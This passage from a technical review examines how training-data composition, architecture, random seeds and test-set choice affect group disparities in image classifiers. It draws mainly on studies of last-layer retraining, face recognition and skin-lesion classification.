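Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, show how much a new last layer can correct when the features are good. They fine-tuned an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on a biased dataset, froze its features, and trained a new last layer on a small set, usually taken from the validation data, with equal numbers of images from each group. They also tried removing the minority groups from the fine-tuning data, which were waterbirds on land and landbirds on water in Waterbirds, and blond men in CelebA. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

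| Data used to train the features | Data used to retrain the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| All groups | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| All groups | Balanced subset of the training data | 90.2% | 80.7% |
| All groups | Balanced subset of the validation data | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| Minority groups removed | None | 31.9% | 21.7% |
| Minority groups removed | Balanced subset of the training data | 89.9% | 89.0% |

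In the third row, the worst group's accuracy improved, but average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2% on Waterbirds and from 95.3% to 91.3% on CelebA. Balancing the classes is also not enough for the method to work. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Kang and colleagues' earlier decoupled training method, which balances classes and reuses the training images, and it reached only 52.9% accuracy on CelebA's worst group.

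Wang and Russakovsky point out that Kirichenko and colleagues had all of CelebA available, while Wang and Russakovsky fine-tuned on much smaller sets, such as 128 or 1,024 images. They give the full dataset's size as 130,216 images, though the standard training set has 162,770. The difference in dataset size between the two studies applies to the stage in which the network learns its features, because the last layer needs far fewer images. LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023), in *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, count 182 blond men in CelebA's validation data, so a balanced set of its four groups has at most 728 images. For Waterbirds, Kirichenko and colleagues used about 500. ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, more than the number of images, so Kirichenko and colleagues added a penalty that sets the weights of many features to zero. Without the penalty,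 worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds was 87.7%.

The large biased dataset still contributed useful features. Kirichenko and colleagues reached 88.3% worst-group accuracy on CelebA when they learned features from the biased data first. When they skipped that step, they reached 73.1% by training a last layer on ImageNet features and 84.4% by fine-tuning the full ImageNet network on only the small balanced set. The full fine-tuning is closer to Wang and Russakovsky's setting.

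The experiments in the last two rows of the table come closer to withholding a group than Wang and Russakovsky's does, because the researchers removed the images themselves. A network whose features were trained without any blond men still recognised them with 89.0% accuracy after its new last layer was trained on some images of them. Features trained on all groups gave 80.7% accuracy when the last layer in both cases was trained on images from the training set. A network tends to give images it has already fitted different features from new images of the same group, so a last layer trained on the fitted images works less well on new ones.

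However, the removed groups were new combinations of familiar attributes. The network had seen blond women and men with other hair colours, so it could learn about blond hair from the women. It might do much worse on a group with a distinctive appearance, such as bar soap when the training images show only pump bottles. The networks also started from ImageNet weights, which already provided many useful features. On Waterbirds, which has fewer than 5,000 training images, Kirichenko and colleagues reached only 53.9% worst-group accuracy without ImageNet pretraining, even with all groups in the training data. On CelebA, they still reached 85.0%.

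Later studies support the idea that retraining helps mainly because of counterexamples. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (Hill, LaBonte and colleagues, 2025) traced the benefit mainly to better group balance in the retraining data. When those data had the same group balance as the original training set, retraining was no better than ordinary training. An earlier finding by LaBonte and colleagues had seemed to suggest another cause, because retraining the last layer could help even when few of the retraining images came from the worst group.

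Balancing the classes can also make the groups more balanced. Blond men make up 0.9% of CelebA's training images, but their share rises to about 3% when half of each batch is blond people. LaBonte and colleagues reached 73.7% worst-group accuracy on CelebA with balanced classes, compared with 87.0% with balanced groups.

Retraining the last layer on balanced groups may not remove a bias completely. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, examined this method on medical data and found that it can improve worst-group accuracy but remains susceptible to spurious correlations. This agrees with what Salman and colleagues found for fixed features.

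## Experiments that vary the make-up of the training set and hold the network fixed

In a composition sweep, researchers train the same network many times on datasets of the same total size, vary only the groups' shares, and test every copy on the same images. Plotting a group's accuracy against its share gives a dose-response curve. The more steeply the curve rises, the more a larger share helps the group. Neither Salman and colleagues nor Wang and Russakovsky changed how many of the pretraining images came from a particular group.

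Most of these experiments come from face recognition. A developer trains a network to classify photographs by the person they show, with one class for each of several thousand people. The developer then discards the last layer and uses the features from the remaining layers to compare photographs of people who were not in the training data. In face verification, the system reports that two photographs show the same person if their features are similar enough. In face identification, it searches a collection of photographs, called the gallery, for the one with the most similar features.

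These tests do not use the last layer, so any effect of the training data must come through the features. This makes the sweeps relevant to pretraining, since transfer learning reuses the source model's features. However, the sweeps involve no fine-tuning, and the networks are tested on the same kind of task they were trained on. The sweeps can show that a dataset's composition changes the features, but not whether the change would persist after further training on other data.

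### Racial mixes of equal size

In *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on each of 89 mixes of faces, all with 5,000 people and 18 images per person. The faces came from BUPT-Balancedface, a dataset that sorts people into four categories (African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian), sometimes in conflict with how they identify. The researchers tested verification on 6,000 pairs of photographs from each category, where guessing would be right about half the time. They measured unevenness as the variance of the four accuracies, which is the average squared distance from their mean.

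| Training mix | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Mean | Variance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% each | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% | 13.5 |
| 30% African, 23.3% each other group | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% | 8.2 |
| 60% African, 13.3% each other group | 76.0% | 72.1% | 80.7% | 75.8% | 76.1% | 9.5 |
| 100% African | 78.9% | 71.1% | 77.3% | 76.7% | 76.0% | 8.8 |
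| 50% African, 50% Caucasian | 76.4% | 72.9% | 83.7% | 77.1% | 77.5% | 15.2 |
| 25% African, 75% Asian | 71.5% | 70.2% | 72.1% | 70.4% | 71.0% | 0.6 |

The highest accuracy and the most even results both came from unequal mixes. Raising the African share from an equal 25% to 30% cut the variance between groups by more than a third and left mean accuracy unchanged. The mix with 60% African faces did at least as well as the equal mix on every group.

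Low variance can also come with lower accuracy. The network with the lowest variance, 0.6, was less accurate than the one trained on the equal mix for every group, even Asian faces, whose share of the training set had tripled. A developer who looked only at the variance would choose this network, although its results are more even mainly because it is much worse at recognising Caucasian and Indian faces.

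The comparison between 25% and 30% is weaker than it looks, because Gwilliam and colleagues report only one training run per mix. In 22 of their mixes, the shares were close to equal, with no group above 30%. The variance in accuracy across groups ranged from 8.2 to 14.3 in these mixes and averaged 11.4. The mix with 30% African faces had the lowest variance of the 22, while the equal mix, at 13.5, had a higher variance than most. Small changes in accuracy also have large effects on the variance. If accuracy on Caucasian faces had been half a point lower in the equal mix, the variance would have been 12.1. When the researchers ran a different experiment five times with the same loss function, accuracies typically varied by 0.2 to 0.7 points. The variance was also below 10 when the African share was 40%, 60% or 100%, which is better evidence than the comparison between 25% and 30%.

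The table below uses the same data to show how accuracy on each group changes as that group's share of the training set rises. Each column covers one group, and the other three groups split the rest of the training set equally.

| Group's own share | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 25% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% |
| 40% | 74.5% | 71.6% | 81.4% | 74.3% |
| 60% | 76.0% | 69.9% | 82.5% | 73.2% |
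| 100% | 78.9% | 66.0% | 84.2% | 74.3% |

The curve rises for African and Caucasian faces but falls for Asian faces. A network trained only on Caucasian faces was 73.1% accurate on Asian faces, seven percentage points better than one trained only on Asian faces. Under-representation therefore cannot explain the low accuracy on Asian faces in this experiment. Gwilliam and colleagues suggest face size as one possible cause. Asian and Indian faces often filled more of the picture in the training photographs than in the test photographs, while African and Caucasian faces were about the same size in both.

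In a separate experiment, they trained on one group at a time with four methods that differed mainly in their loss functions. The results clustered by training group rather than by method. Accuracy on African faces was between 73.7% and 85.5% for networks trained on African faces, and between 56.1% and 58.6% for those trained on Asian faces. The researchers conclude that data are the determining factor, although the method also mattered, with a spread of almost 12 points among the networks trained on African faces. All four methods used a ResNet-50, so the experiment cannot show whether the data matter more than the architecture.

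### Men and women in the training set

With only two groups, one number describes the mix, which makes the curve easier to read. Cherepanova, Reich and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Dive into Dataset Imbalance and Bias in Face Identification*, varied the proportion of men and women in training sets of 70,000 CelebA images. Each set had 3,967 people, with about 18 images each. The test set had 14,000 images, half of men and half of women. A network identified a test image correctly if the other test image it scored as most similar showed the same person. These are the results for a ResNet-50 trained with CosFace, a loss function common in face recognition.

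| Men's share of the people in training | Accuracy on men | Accuracy on women |
|---|---:|---:|
| 0% | 82.8% | 87.3% |
| 10% | 88.1% | 87.6% |
| 20% | 89.7% | 87.7% |
| 50% | 92.7% | 88.0% |
| 80% | 93.8% | 86.8% |
| 90% | 94.4% | 85.3% |
| 100% | 94.0% | 80.7% |

Most of the accuracy loss occurred when a group's share of the training set fell below 10%. Reducing women's share from 50% to 10% lowered accuracy on women by 2.7 points, and removing the remaining women lowered it by another 4.6. For men, the corresponding losses were 4.6 and 5.3 points. A 10% share of this dataset was still 397 people and 7,000 images, so in a smaller dataset accuracy might start to fall steeply at a higher share.

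With equal shares of men and women in the training set, the error rate was 12.0% for women and 7.3% for men. Cherepanova and colleagues found that the two rates became roughly equal only when the training set was about 10% male and 90% female, and this held for every combination of network and loss function they tried. In the table, the gap closes because accuracy on men falls by 4.6 points, while accuracy on women is also slightly lower than with equal shares.

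*Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy* (2023) reviews a similar experiment on face verification by Albiero and colleagues. They trained a ResNet-50 from scratch on each of five mixes of men and women, all with 22,499 people and about 1.9 million images. They set the threshold so that the system wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of different people, then measured the proportion of same-person pairs it accepted. On police photographs of Caucasian people, the network trained on equal shares of men and women accepted 99.24% of same-person pairs for men and 97.45% for women.

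Of the five mixes, the one with 75% women had the smallest gap, with rates of 98.59% for men and 97.57% for women. Most of the narrowing again came from worse results for men. On photographs of African Americans, the same change helped women more than it hurt men, raising the rate for women from 98.44% to 98.85% and lowering the rate for men from 99.72% to 99.43%. The network trained only on women did slightly worse on African American women than the one trained on 75% women, so images of men helped somewhat in recognising women.

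### People, images and sampling rules

How well a face dataset represents a group depends on more than the number of images of that group. Cherepanova and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on two datasets, each with 14,000 images of women and 56,000 of men. Accuracy on women was 86.8% when the images showed 793 women, with about 18 images each, and 72.2% when they showed 3,967 women, with about 3.5 images each.

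Much of this difference came from the sampling rule, which followed the common practice of showing the network every person equally often, however many images that person had. A woman with three or four images appeared as often as a man with 14, so her few images were repeated many times. Without this rule, networks were much less sensitive to the number of images per person. Oversampling greatly improved recall on the rare vehicles in Francazi and colleagues' experiment, but here a similar form of balancing made results worse for the under-represented group.

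Gwilliam and colleagues also compared adding images of people already in the training set with adding new people. They started with 10 images of each of 2,500 people per group, then enlarged one group by half. Adding five images of each existing person almost always improved accuracy more than adding 1,250 new people with 10 images each. Adding five images of each Caucasian person improved accuracy on African and Caucasian faces by nearly the same amount, so the benefit was not limited to the enlarged group.

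The composition of the test set can hide the effects of the training set. Developers often split one dataset at random into training and test images, so a group that is rare in one is also rare in the other. In face identification, a gallery with fewer women gives the system fewer women to confuse with any given woman. Cherepanova and colleagues reproduced this kind of split by giving the training and test sets the same mix of women and men. When the share of women in both sets fell from 50% to 10% of the people, a ResNet-50's measured accuracy on women rose from 89.8% to 92.1%. On the fixed, balanced test set, its accuracy on women fell from 88.0% to 85.3%.

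When the researchers instead varied the number of images per person, the imbalanced test set had the opposite effect. The gallery held fewer images of each woman, so the system had fewer chances to find a correct match. When women made up 20% of the images, accuracy on women was 44.9% on a test set with the same imbalance and 72.2% on the balanced test set. An imbalanced test set can therefore make the same kind of training bias look much smaller or much larger than it is.

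### Share compared with scarcity

In all of these sweeps, a group with a smaller share also had fewer people or fewer images. Researchers can separate the effect of a small share from the effect of having little data by holding a group's count constant and changing the amount of data from other groups. If a small share is harmful in itself, adding data from other groups should reduce accuracy on the group whose count is held constant.

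Data from Kolla and Savadamuthu (2022), *The Impact of Racial Distribution in Training Data on Face Recognition Bias*, allow this comparison, although they did not set out to test it. They trained a ResNet-50 on each of the 15 possible combinations of the four groups in BUPT-Balancedface, and on one other dataset. Each included group contributed 7,000 people, so combinations with more groups had larger training sets. The next table gives verification accuracy on each group, averaged where several combinations fit the same description.

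| Training data | Group's own share | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Only the three other groups | 0% | 83.1% | 85.6% | 92.1% | 92.1% |
| Only the group itself | 100% | 89.8% | 89.2% | 92.4% | 88.4% |
| The group and one other | 50% | 92.5% | 92.6% | 95.1% | 92.8% |
| The group and two others | 33% | 93.9% | 94.0% | 96.3% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 25% | 94.9% | 94.4% | 97.0% | 95.5% |

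As a group's share fell from 100% to 25%, accuracy on that group rose by about five points or more. The network evidently learned features from other groups' faces that were useful for everyone. For Indian faces, a network trained on 21,000 people from the other three groups even did better than one trained on 7,000 Indian people. Training only on other groups' data helped least with African faces, and Kolla and Savadamuthu found that the networks' features for African faces were the furthest from those for the other groups.

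Part of the improvement may come from longer training. Kolla and Savadamuthu trained every network for 35 passes through its dataset, so the network with all four groups took about four times as many steps as a network with only one. Also, every group included in training made up at least 25% of the dataset, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a group is present but rare.

The other dataset, MS1MV3, has about five million images of 91,000 people, and is 76.3% Caucasian and only 2.6% Indian. It contains fewer Indian people, and fewer images of them, than BUPT-Balancedface. The network trained on MS1MV3 was nevertheless more accurate on Indian faces, at 97.3% compared with 95.5%. A large, imbalanced dataset can therefore lead to higher accuracy for a rare group than a smaller, balanced one, even if the large dataset has fewer images of that group.

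Whether the larger dataset is also fairer depends on the measure. The standard deviation of the four accuracies was almost the same for both datasets, at 1.16 points for MS1MV3 and 1.13 for BUPT-Balancedface. But after training on MS1MV3, the error rate on Asian faces was 3.7 times the rate on Caucasian faces, compared with 1.9 times after training on BUPT-Balancedface. Kolla and Savadamuthu point out that smaller absolute differences do not necessarily mean less bias.

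A related test removes data from only one group. Gong, Liu and Jain (2020), in *Mitigating Face Recognition Bias via Group Adaptive Classifier*, reduced the number of White people in BUPT-Balancedface from 7,000 to zero in steps, while keeping 7,000 people in each of the other three groups. (They use "White" and "Black" for the dataset's Caucasian and African categories.) Black people's share of the training set rose from 25% to 33%, but accuracy on Black faces fell from 94.8% to 92.3%. The other two non-White groups also lost accuracy, by 1.6 and 2.6 points, so a larger share of the training set did not make up for the loss of useful data.

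Accuracy on White faces followed a curve like the one for men and women. It fell by only 0.8 points when Gong and colleagues cut the number of White people from 7,000 to 1,000, about 5% of those in the training set, and by another 2.8 when they removed the rest. The standard deviation of accuracy across groups was lowest with no White faces, but every group then did worse than with balanced data. Their network used different filters for different groups, unlike an ordinary CNN. With no White faces in the training set, the filters for that group presumably had no images to learn from, which may have made the final drop larger.

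Albiero and colleagues got less uniform results. They removed images of men from a dataset until the number of men equalled the number of women, which raised women's share of the images from 41% to 50%. They kept every image of a woman. With the ordinary classification loss, the proportion of same-person pairs that the network accepted rose from 76.7% to 83.7% for Caucasian women. With a newer loss that requires a wider separation between people, the proportion hardly changed for Caucasian women and fell from 86.7% to 82.8% for African American women. Raising a group's share without changing its number of images can therefore help or hurt, depending on the loss used in training.

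On the whole, these face recognition results suggest that making up a moderately small share of the training set does a group little harm if it has enough images. They seem to conflict with Fang and colleagues' experiment, in which rare classes did worse when the other classes were larger. The difference probably has two causes. The majority classes in that experiment were 1,000 times as large as the rare ones, a far more extreme ratio than in the BUPT-Balancedface combinations. Fang and colleagues also measured accuracy with the original last layer, where the weight vectors of rare classes can merge, whereas face recognition systems discard that layer.

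### Why equal shares can leave unequal errors

Equal shares of the training data produce equal errors only if error depends on share in the same way for each group. Suppose, as an invented example, that the error on group A is 2% + 1%/*a*, where *a* is A's share, and the error on group B is 5% + 1%/*b*, where *b* is B's share. B is then harder to recognise than A at any given share. With equal shares, the errors are 4% on A and 7% on B. With about 23% of the data from A and 77% from B, both errors are 6.3%, so B's error has fallen by 0.7 points and A's has risen by 2.3. Something similar happened in the face identification sweep, where the gap between men and women closed mainly because errors on men increased.

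One reason for the different curves is that photographs of some groups contain less useful information. In the police photographs that Albiero and colleagues used, the face usually filled 25% to 45% of the picture for women and 45% to 70% for men, a difference due mostly to hairstyles. The researchers masked the outer part of every picture and selected photographs of men with about the same visible area as those of women. Among African American and Caucasian people, the system then no longer missed matches between photographs of the same person more often for women than for men. It still wrongly matched different women more often than different men. The network was the same before and after the masking, so the imbalance in its training data was not the main cause of the missed matches.

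Image quality is another possible cause. Kolla and Savadamuthu scored the photographs with an automatic quality measure and found that African faces had the highest average score and Asian faces the lowest. They suggest that this helps explain why training on African faces gave the most even results. Image quality does not explain how the groups ranked in accuracy after balanced training, because Caucasian faces had the highest accuracy but scored below African and Indian faces for quality in the test set. The quality measure is itself a trained model and may be biased, as the researchers acknowledge.

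Groups of equal size can also differ in make-up. A gender classifier estimated that women made up only 1.6% of the African test photographs, compared with 25% to 32% for the other groups. The accuracy figures for African faces are therefore based almost entirely on men, and balancing the data by race did not balance the combinations of race and gender.

Finally, one group's test may be easier. In Gong and colleagues' experiment, accuracy was higher on White faces than on Black or East Asian faces even when the training set contained no White people. They conclude that either White faces are easier to verify or the White test photographs are less challenging. Cherepanova and colleagues found that even untrained networks with random weights recognised men better than women.

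### Sex and age in skin-lesion images

Faces are an unusual subject because every person is a separate class and the test measures fine differences between similar images. In *Effect of Demographic Bias on Skin Lesion Classification*, Raumanns, Schouten and colleagues (2026) studied a more typical medical task, distinguishing malignant from benign skin lesions. Across a series of runs, they started from the same ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet and varied the composition of the new training data, so their study concerns imbalance in the target data.

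The researchers used linear programming, a mathematical optimization method, to select the largest set of images that satisfied fixed ratios. They varied the proportion of men and women while keeping equal numbers of malignant and benign lesions, and equal numbers of patients above and below 60. They made seven mixes, from all men to all women, with about 3,500 training images each. They trained on five random selections of every mix and tested on balanced data.

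The ordinary classifier had a higher AUC for men than for women when men supplied 75%, 95% or 100% of the training images. The AUCs were about the same when men supplied 50%, 25% or 5%, and women had the higher AUC only when the training set contained no men. As with faces, a small number of men prevented most of the harm to men. A 5% share was only about 175 images, though the ImageNet weights may have reduced the number the network needed.

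Raumanns and colleagues also tried two methods of reducing the bias. One trained the network to predict the patient's sex as well as the diagnosis, and the other discouraged it from using features that reveal sex. Neither removed men's advantage when most of the training images came from men. When only 5% came from women, the part of the network that predicted sex nearly always classified women as men with high confidence, because it had too few images of women to learn the difference between the sexes that the method relied on.

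The results for age were different. The researchers divided patients into five age brackets and compared training sets with mostly younger patients, a balanced mix, or mostly older patients. AUC generally declined with age in all three sets and was highest for patients aged 50 or under. In the set with mostly older patients, this youngest bracket supplied only 5% of the training images, or about 120, while patients over 80 supplied 35%. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that wrinkles, pigmentation and visible blood vessels make lesions harder to classify on older skin. If so, changing the proportions of the age groups would not be enough to equalise their results.

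The older age mix had about half as many training images as the younger one, so the effect of composition on any single age bracket is uncertain. This size difference does not explain why the classifiers performed best on the youngest patients in every mix. The researchers did not test for significance because they considered five runs per mix too few. On two outside collections, the classifiers' AUCs were considerably lower and the differences between men and women were generally smaller.

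The size of the dataset may matter here too. Raumanns and colleagues contrast their results with an earlier evaluation of a commercial skin-cancer CNN trained on more than 150,000 images, mostly from men. That evaluation found no statistically significant difference between the sexes on a balanced test set. Raumanns and colleagues suggest that the larger dataset contained enough varied images of women despite their smaller share, which agrees with the results for MS1MV3. But the two skin-lesion networks also differed in their training images and methods, so the comparison cannot confirm this explanation.

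## Experiments that vary the architecture and hold the data fixed

A composition sweep trains one network design on datasets of different composition to measure the effect of the data. The reverse experiment trains many designs on the same data. Neither experiment alone can show how much of a disparity comes from the data and how much from the architecture, because the effect of each may depend on the other.

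### Two datasets and two architectures

Suppose researchers train each of two architectures, P and Q, on a balanced dataset and a skewed one, then measure the gap in error rate between two groups. The figures below are invented and in percentage points.

| | Balanced data | Skewed data |
|---|---:|---:|
| Architecture P | 2 | 6 |
| Architecture Q | 4 | 12 |

Skewing the data adds 4 points with P and 8 with Q. Choosing Q instead of P adds 2 points on balanced data and 6 on skewed data. The difference between the two data effects is called the interaction:

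(12 − 4) − (6 − 2) = 4 points.

Going from P on balanced data to Q on skewed data adds 10 points. If the researchers skew the data first and then switch architectures, they attribute 4 points to the data and 6 to the architecture. If they switch architectures first, they attribute 8 to the data and 2 to the architecture. The data's share of the increase is 40% or 80%, depending only on the order of the steps. A researcher who started from P on balanced data and changed only one factor would find an effect of 4 points for the data or 2 for the architecture, and would miss the 4 points that appear only when both change.

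Whether there is an interaction also depends on the scale. Skewing the data triples the gap for both architectures, so this example has no interaction on a ratio scale.

Cherepanova and colleagues repeated their face identification sweep with several networks, so their results include a table comparing architectures trained on the same data. The figures here compare MobileFaceNet, a compact CNN, with ResNet-50, both trained with the CosFace loss. The error ratio is women's error rate divided by men's.

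| | Gap, 50% women in training | Gap, 10% women | Error ratio, 50% women | Error ratio, 10% women |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| MobileFaceNet | 2.1 points | 4.4 points | 1.54 | 2.37 |
| ResNet-50 | 4.7 points | 9.1 points | 1.64 | 2.63 |

The data and the architecture affect the gap in percentage points about equally. Reducing women's share widens it by 2.3 or 4.4 points, and switching to ResNet-50 widens it by 2.6 or 4.7. The data affect the error ratio much more than the architecture does. Reducing women's share adds 0.83 or 0.99 to the ratio, while switching to ResNet-50 adds 0.10 or 0.26. ResNet-50 makes more errors on both men and women, which widens the gap in points without changing the ratio much.

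The interaction was larger when Cherepanova and colleagues kept the same people and reduced women's share of the images from 50% to 20%. Accuracy on women fell by 3.8 points with MobileFaceNet and by 14.2 with ResNet-50. Much of that difference probably came from the sampling rule that shows every person equally often. ResNet-50's larger drop may therefore reflect a poor match between the architecture and the training procedure rather than a weakness of the architecture itself. These figures appear to come from one training run per combination, and none of the networks went through pretraining and fine-tuning.

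### Twenty-nine architectures on the same faces

*Rethinking Bias Mitigation* (Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest experiment on architecture. It trained 29 architectures, including CNNs and transformers, to identify faces, using the same gender-balanced subsets of CelebA and the larger VGGFace2, which has over three million images. Each architecture was trained between 9 and 13 times, with three loss functions, two or more learning rates, and either SGD or AdamW as the optimiser, for a total of 355 runs.

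Their main measure was rank disparity. The rank of a test image is the number of images of other people that the network places closer to it than the nearest image of the same person. A rank of 0 means a correct identification. Rank disparity is

| average rank for men − average rank for women |.

Rank disparity depends on how badly searches fail as well as how often. Suppose four images of men have ranks of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and four of women have ranks of 0, 0, 0 and 12. The averages are 1 and 3, so the rank disparity is 2 and women seem worse off, even though the network misidentified three of the four men and only one of the four women. A few very bad failures can dominate the average, and because the disparity is an absolute value, it doesn't show which group they affect.

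Among networks with an error rate below 30%, the correlation between error and rank disparity was 0.113 on CelebA and 0.291 on VGGFace2. If these are ordinary linear correlations, error rate accounts for only about 1% of the variation in rank disparity on CelebA and 8% on VGGFace2. Picking the most accurate network is therefore not a reliable way to get a small disparity, although the best networks on VGGFace2 had both low error and low disparity.

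Dooley and colleagues conclude that "biases are actually inherent to neural network architectures themselves". Their results support a weaker claim, that networks trained on the same images can differ greatly in disparity. Photographs of men and women can differ in how informative they are even when their numbers are equal, as Albiero and colleagues' masking experiment showed. If women's photographs are harder to match, they are harder for every architecture, though some architectures may match them better than others. The choice of architecture would then change the size of a disparity that still originates in the images.

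A property inherent to an architecture should also persist when the dataset changes. Dooley and colleagues looked for networks that no other network beat on both error and rank disparity. Versions of the DPN and ReXNet architectures met this standard on both VGGFace2 and CelebA, which is some evidence for a stable effect of architecture. Versions of TNT, VoVNet and ResNet met it only on CelebA.

### Training settings and random seeds

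The 355 runs differed in optimizer and loss function as well as architecture. Dooley and colleagues later tested some of the networks on other face datasets without further training. On one of these datasets, a DPN trained with SGD was 93.0% accurate and a DPN trained with AdamW was 78.7% accurate. On a dataset with age labels, two DPNs trained on CelebA with different loss functions had gaps of 27.2 and 31.3 points between their best and worst age groups.

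Dooley and colleagues tried each architecture with several settings, so they could have estimated how much of the variation in disparity came from each factor, but they instead present the runs as scatter plots, which do not separate the factors. *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs* (2026) compared several training choices and found that the optimiser accounted for most of the variance in both accuracy and disparity. It also found that larger models were not consistently fairer, which agrees with Dooley and colleagues, who found no significant correlation between disparity and the number of parameters (adjustable weights). They take this as evidence that architecture itself matters. But they also found no significant correlation with the other design statistics they tested, such as the number of convolutions, so their experiment does not identify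 what makes one architecture fairer than another.

Chance is another possible cause. A random seed is a number that sets a network's starting weights and the order of its training images. Dooley and colleagues retrained only their best networks with three seeds each, and some of these networks, including VoVNet and DenseNet, had very large standard errors. Among 355 single runs, some of those with the lowest disparity were probably just lucky.

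To separate the effect of design from that of chance, researchers can train every design with every seed and measure how much of the variance each explains. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) did this for speech models, with three seeds and three levels of compression. The seed accounted for 85.3% of the variance in the gap between ethnic groups, while compression accounted for 87.5% of the variance in the gender gap and 90.8% in the age gap. Seeds can therefore matter much more for one attribute than for another in the same networks, though image classifiers may behave differently from speech models.

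### Searching for a fairer architecture

Dooley and colleagues then used an automated search to design networks with low error and low rank disparity. They started from DPN, which consists of repeated blocks, and allowed nine choices for each of the three operations in a block, giving 729 possible architectures. The search also covered the loss function, optimiser and learning rate. It trained many candidates briefly, continued training the most promising ones, and used the results to select new candidates.

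The search on CelebA produced three networks with error rates of 3.2% to 4.1% and rank disparities of 1.96 to 2.27. In the test data, at least one of them beat each existing architecture on both measures, except for one architecture with an error rate of 13%. The search on VGGFace2 produced a network with an error rate of 3.66% and a rank disparity of 0.23, compared with 0.27 for the original DPN. The paper gives DPN's error rate as 3.56% in one place and 3.98% in another, so it is unclear whether the new network was better on both measures or only on disparity.

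These improvements may not come from the architectures alone. The search could choose any learning rate within a wide range, and two of the three winning designs that Dooley and colleagues illustrate used rates of about 0.28 and 0.32 with SGD. The existing architectures were trained only at their default rates and one or two standard ones, such as 0.1. Giving the original DPN an equally thorough search over learning rates, optimisers and losses would show how much the new blocks contributed.

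Dooley and colleagues also combined the new networks with existing methods of reducing bias. One method randomly changes some training labels in the group with the higher accuracy. It had very different effects on the three networks from the CelebA search.

| Network | Error, original | Rank disparity, original | Error, labels changed | Rank disparity, labels changed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| SMAC_000 | 3.25% | 2.18 | 5.20% | 0.03 |
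| SMAC_010 | 4.14% | 2.27 | 12.27% | 5.46 |
| SMAC_680 | 3.22% | 1.96 | 12.42% | 4.50 |

The paper highlights the disparity of 0.03, but the same method more than doubled the disparity of the other two networks. The method's effect may depend strongly on the architecture, but the table gives no margins of error, so the difference could also be due to chance.

To find out why the VGGFace2 network was fairer, Dooley and colleagues trained a small classifier to predict gender from its features. The classifier was 70.0% accurate on the last layer's features, compared with 86.0% to 90.7% for three versions of DPN, so gender is harder to recover from the VGGFace2 network's features. But this test measures something closer to Li and colleagues' second kind of bias, dependence on an attribute, and does not establish that removing gender information made the errors more equal.

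### Disparities before any training

Cherepanova and colleagues removed training data from the comparison by testing networks with random weights, using two architectures and ten random initialisations. On a balanced test set, both architectures identified men more accurately than women. Accuracy was also higher on men when men made up 80% of the test images than on women when women made up 80%.

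Under-representation in the training data cannot explain this difference, because these networks had no training data. Dooley and colleagues cite the difference as evidence that architectures have built-in biases. However, the result depends on the test images as well as the architecture. An untrained CNN still turns colours and patterns into features, so it can match two photographs with similar lighting, clothing or backgrounds. If different photographs of the same man tend to look more alike than different photographs of the same woman, even a direct comparison of pixels would identify men more often. Cherepanova and colleagues conclude only that there are sources of bias beyond those they studied.

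Running that pixel comparison on the same photographs would help to separate the two explanations. If the pixels alone produced a similar gap, the architecture would not be needed to explain it, but a gap that varied widely among untrained architectures would mean that the architecture matters. Neither result would show whether the initial disparity lasts through training, because training changes the features greatly and a trained network could favour men for other reasons.

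On chest X-rays, classifiers built on an untrained network also showed racial gaps about as large as classifiers built on pretrained networks did. Lotfinia and colleagues froze a transformer with random weights and trained only a last layer on its features for each of 13 findings, such as pneumonia. False positive rates differed significantly between racial groups in all 13 classifiers, with a median difference of 9.3 percentage points within hospitals, compared with 9.2 points for classifiers built on public pretrained networks. The similarity suggests that the gaps come from something all the classifiers shared, such as the patients, the data used to train the last layer or the way the researchers set the threshold.

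### Different test sets and different pretraining

In *Exploring Disparity-Accuracy Trade-offs in Face Recognition Systems*, Jaiswal, Basu and colleagues (2025) compared the roles of datasets, architectures and loss functions. They trained networks to classify faces as male or female and measured the accuracy on men minus the accuracy on women. The study covers 266 configurations of ten models, four loss functions (alone or combined) and seven test sets.

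The seven datasets were used only for testing. All ten models were trained or fine-tuned on Adience, which has 8,107 images of men and 9,356 of women, so the experiment provides no evidence about how the composition of training data affects bias. It does show that the choice of test images can reverse the apparent direction of a bias. CelebSET contains 800 photographs of male Hollywood celebrities and 800 of female ones, while FARFace contains 931 photographs of male cricketers and 931 of female cricketers. The networks were generally less accurate on men in CelebSET and on women in FARFace, a pattern that an architecture with a fixed bias against women would not produce.

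The ten models are versions of three systems. LibfaceID is a small CNN that Jaiswal and colleagues trained from scratch. ViT-Face is a pretrained transformer, and InstructBLIP is a pretrained system that combines an image network with a language model. LibfaceID's accuracy ranged from 60% to 95%, with disparities of up to 40 points. InstructBLIP averaged at least 90% accuracy, with an average disparity of 12 points or less. The researchers suggest that larger models may be key to reducing disparity.

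But the small CNN was also the only system without pretraining, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of size, architecture and pretraining. A further result suggests that a transformer is not necessary. Jaiswal and colleagues tested a ResNet-34, a CNN that other researchers had trained on the racially balanced FairFace dataset. Before any fine-tuning on Adience, it was over 90% accurate on all six test sets they report, though its disparity still ranged from 0.1 points on CelebSET to 16.4 on FARFace. This network was deeper than LibfaceID and had already been trained on faces, so the result does not show which of those differences mattered.

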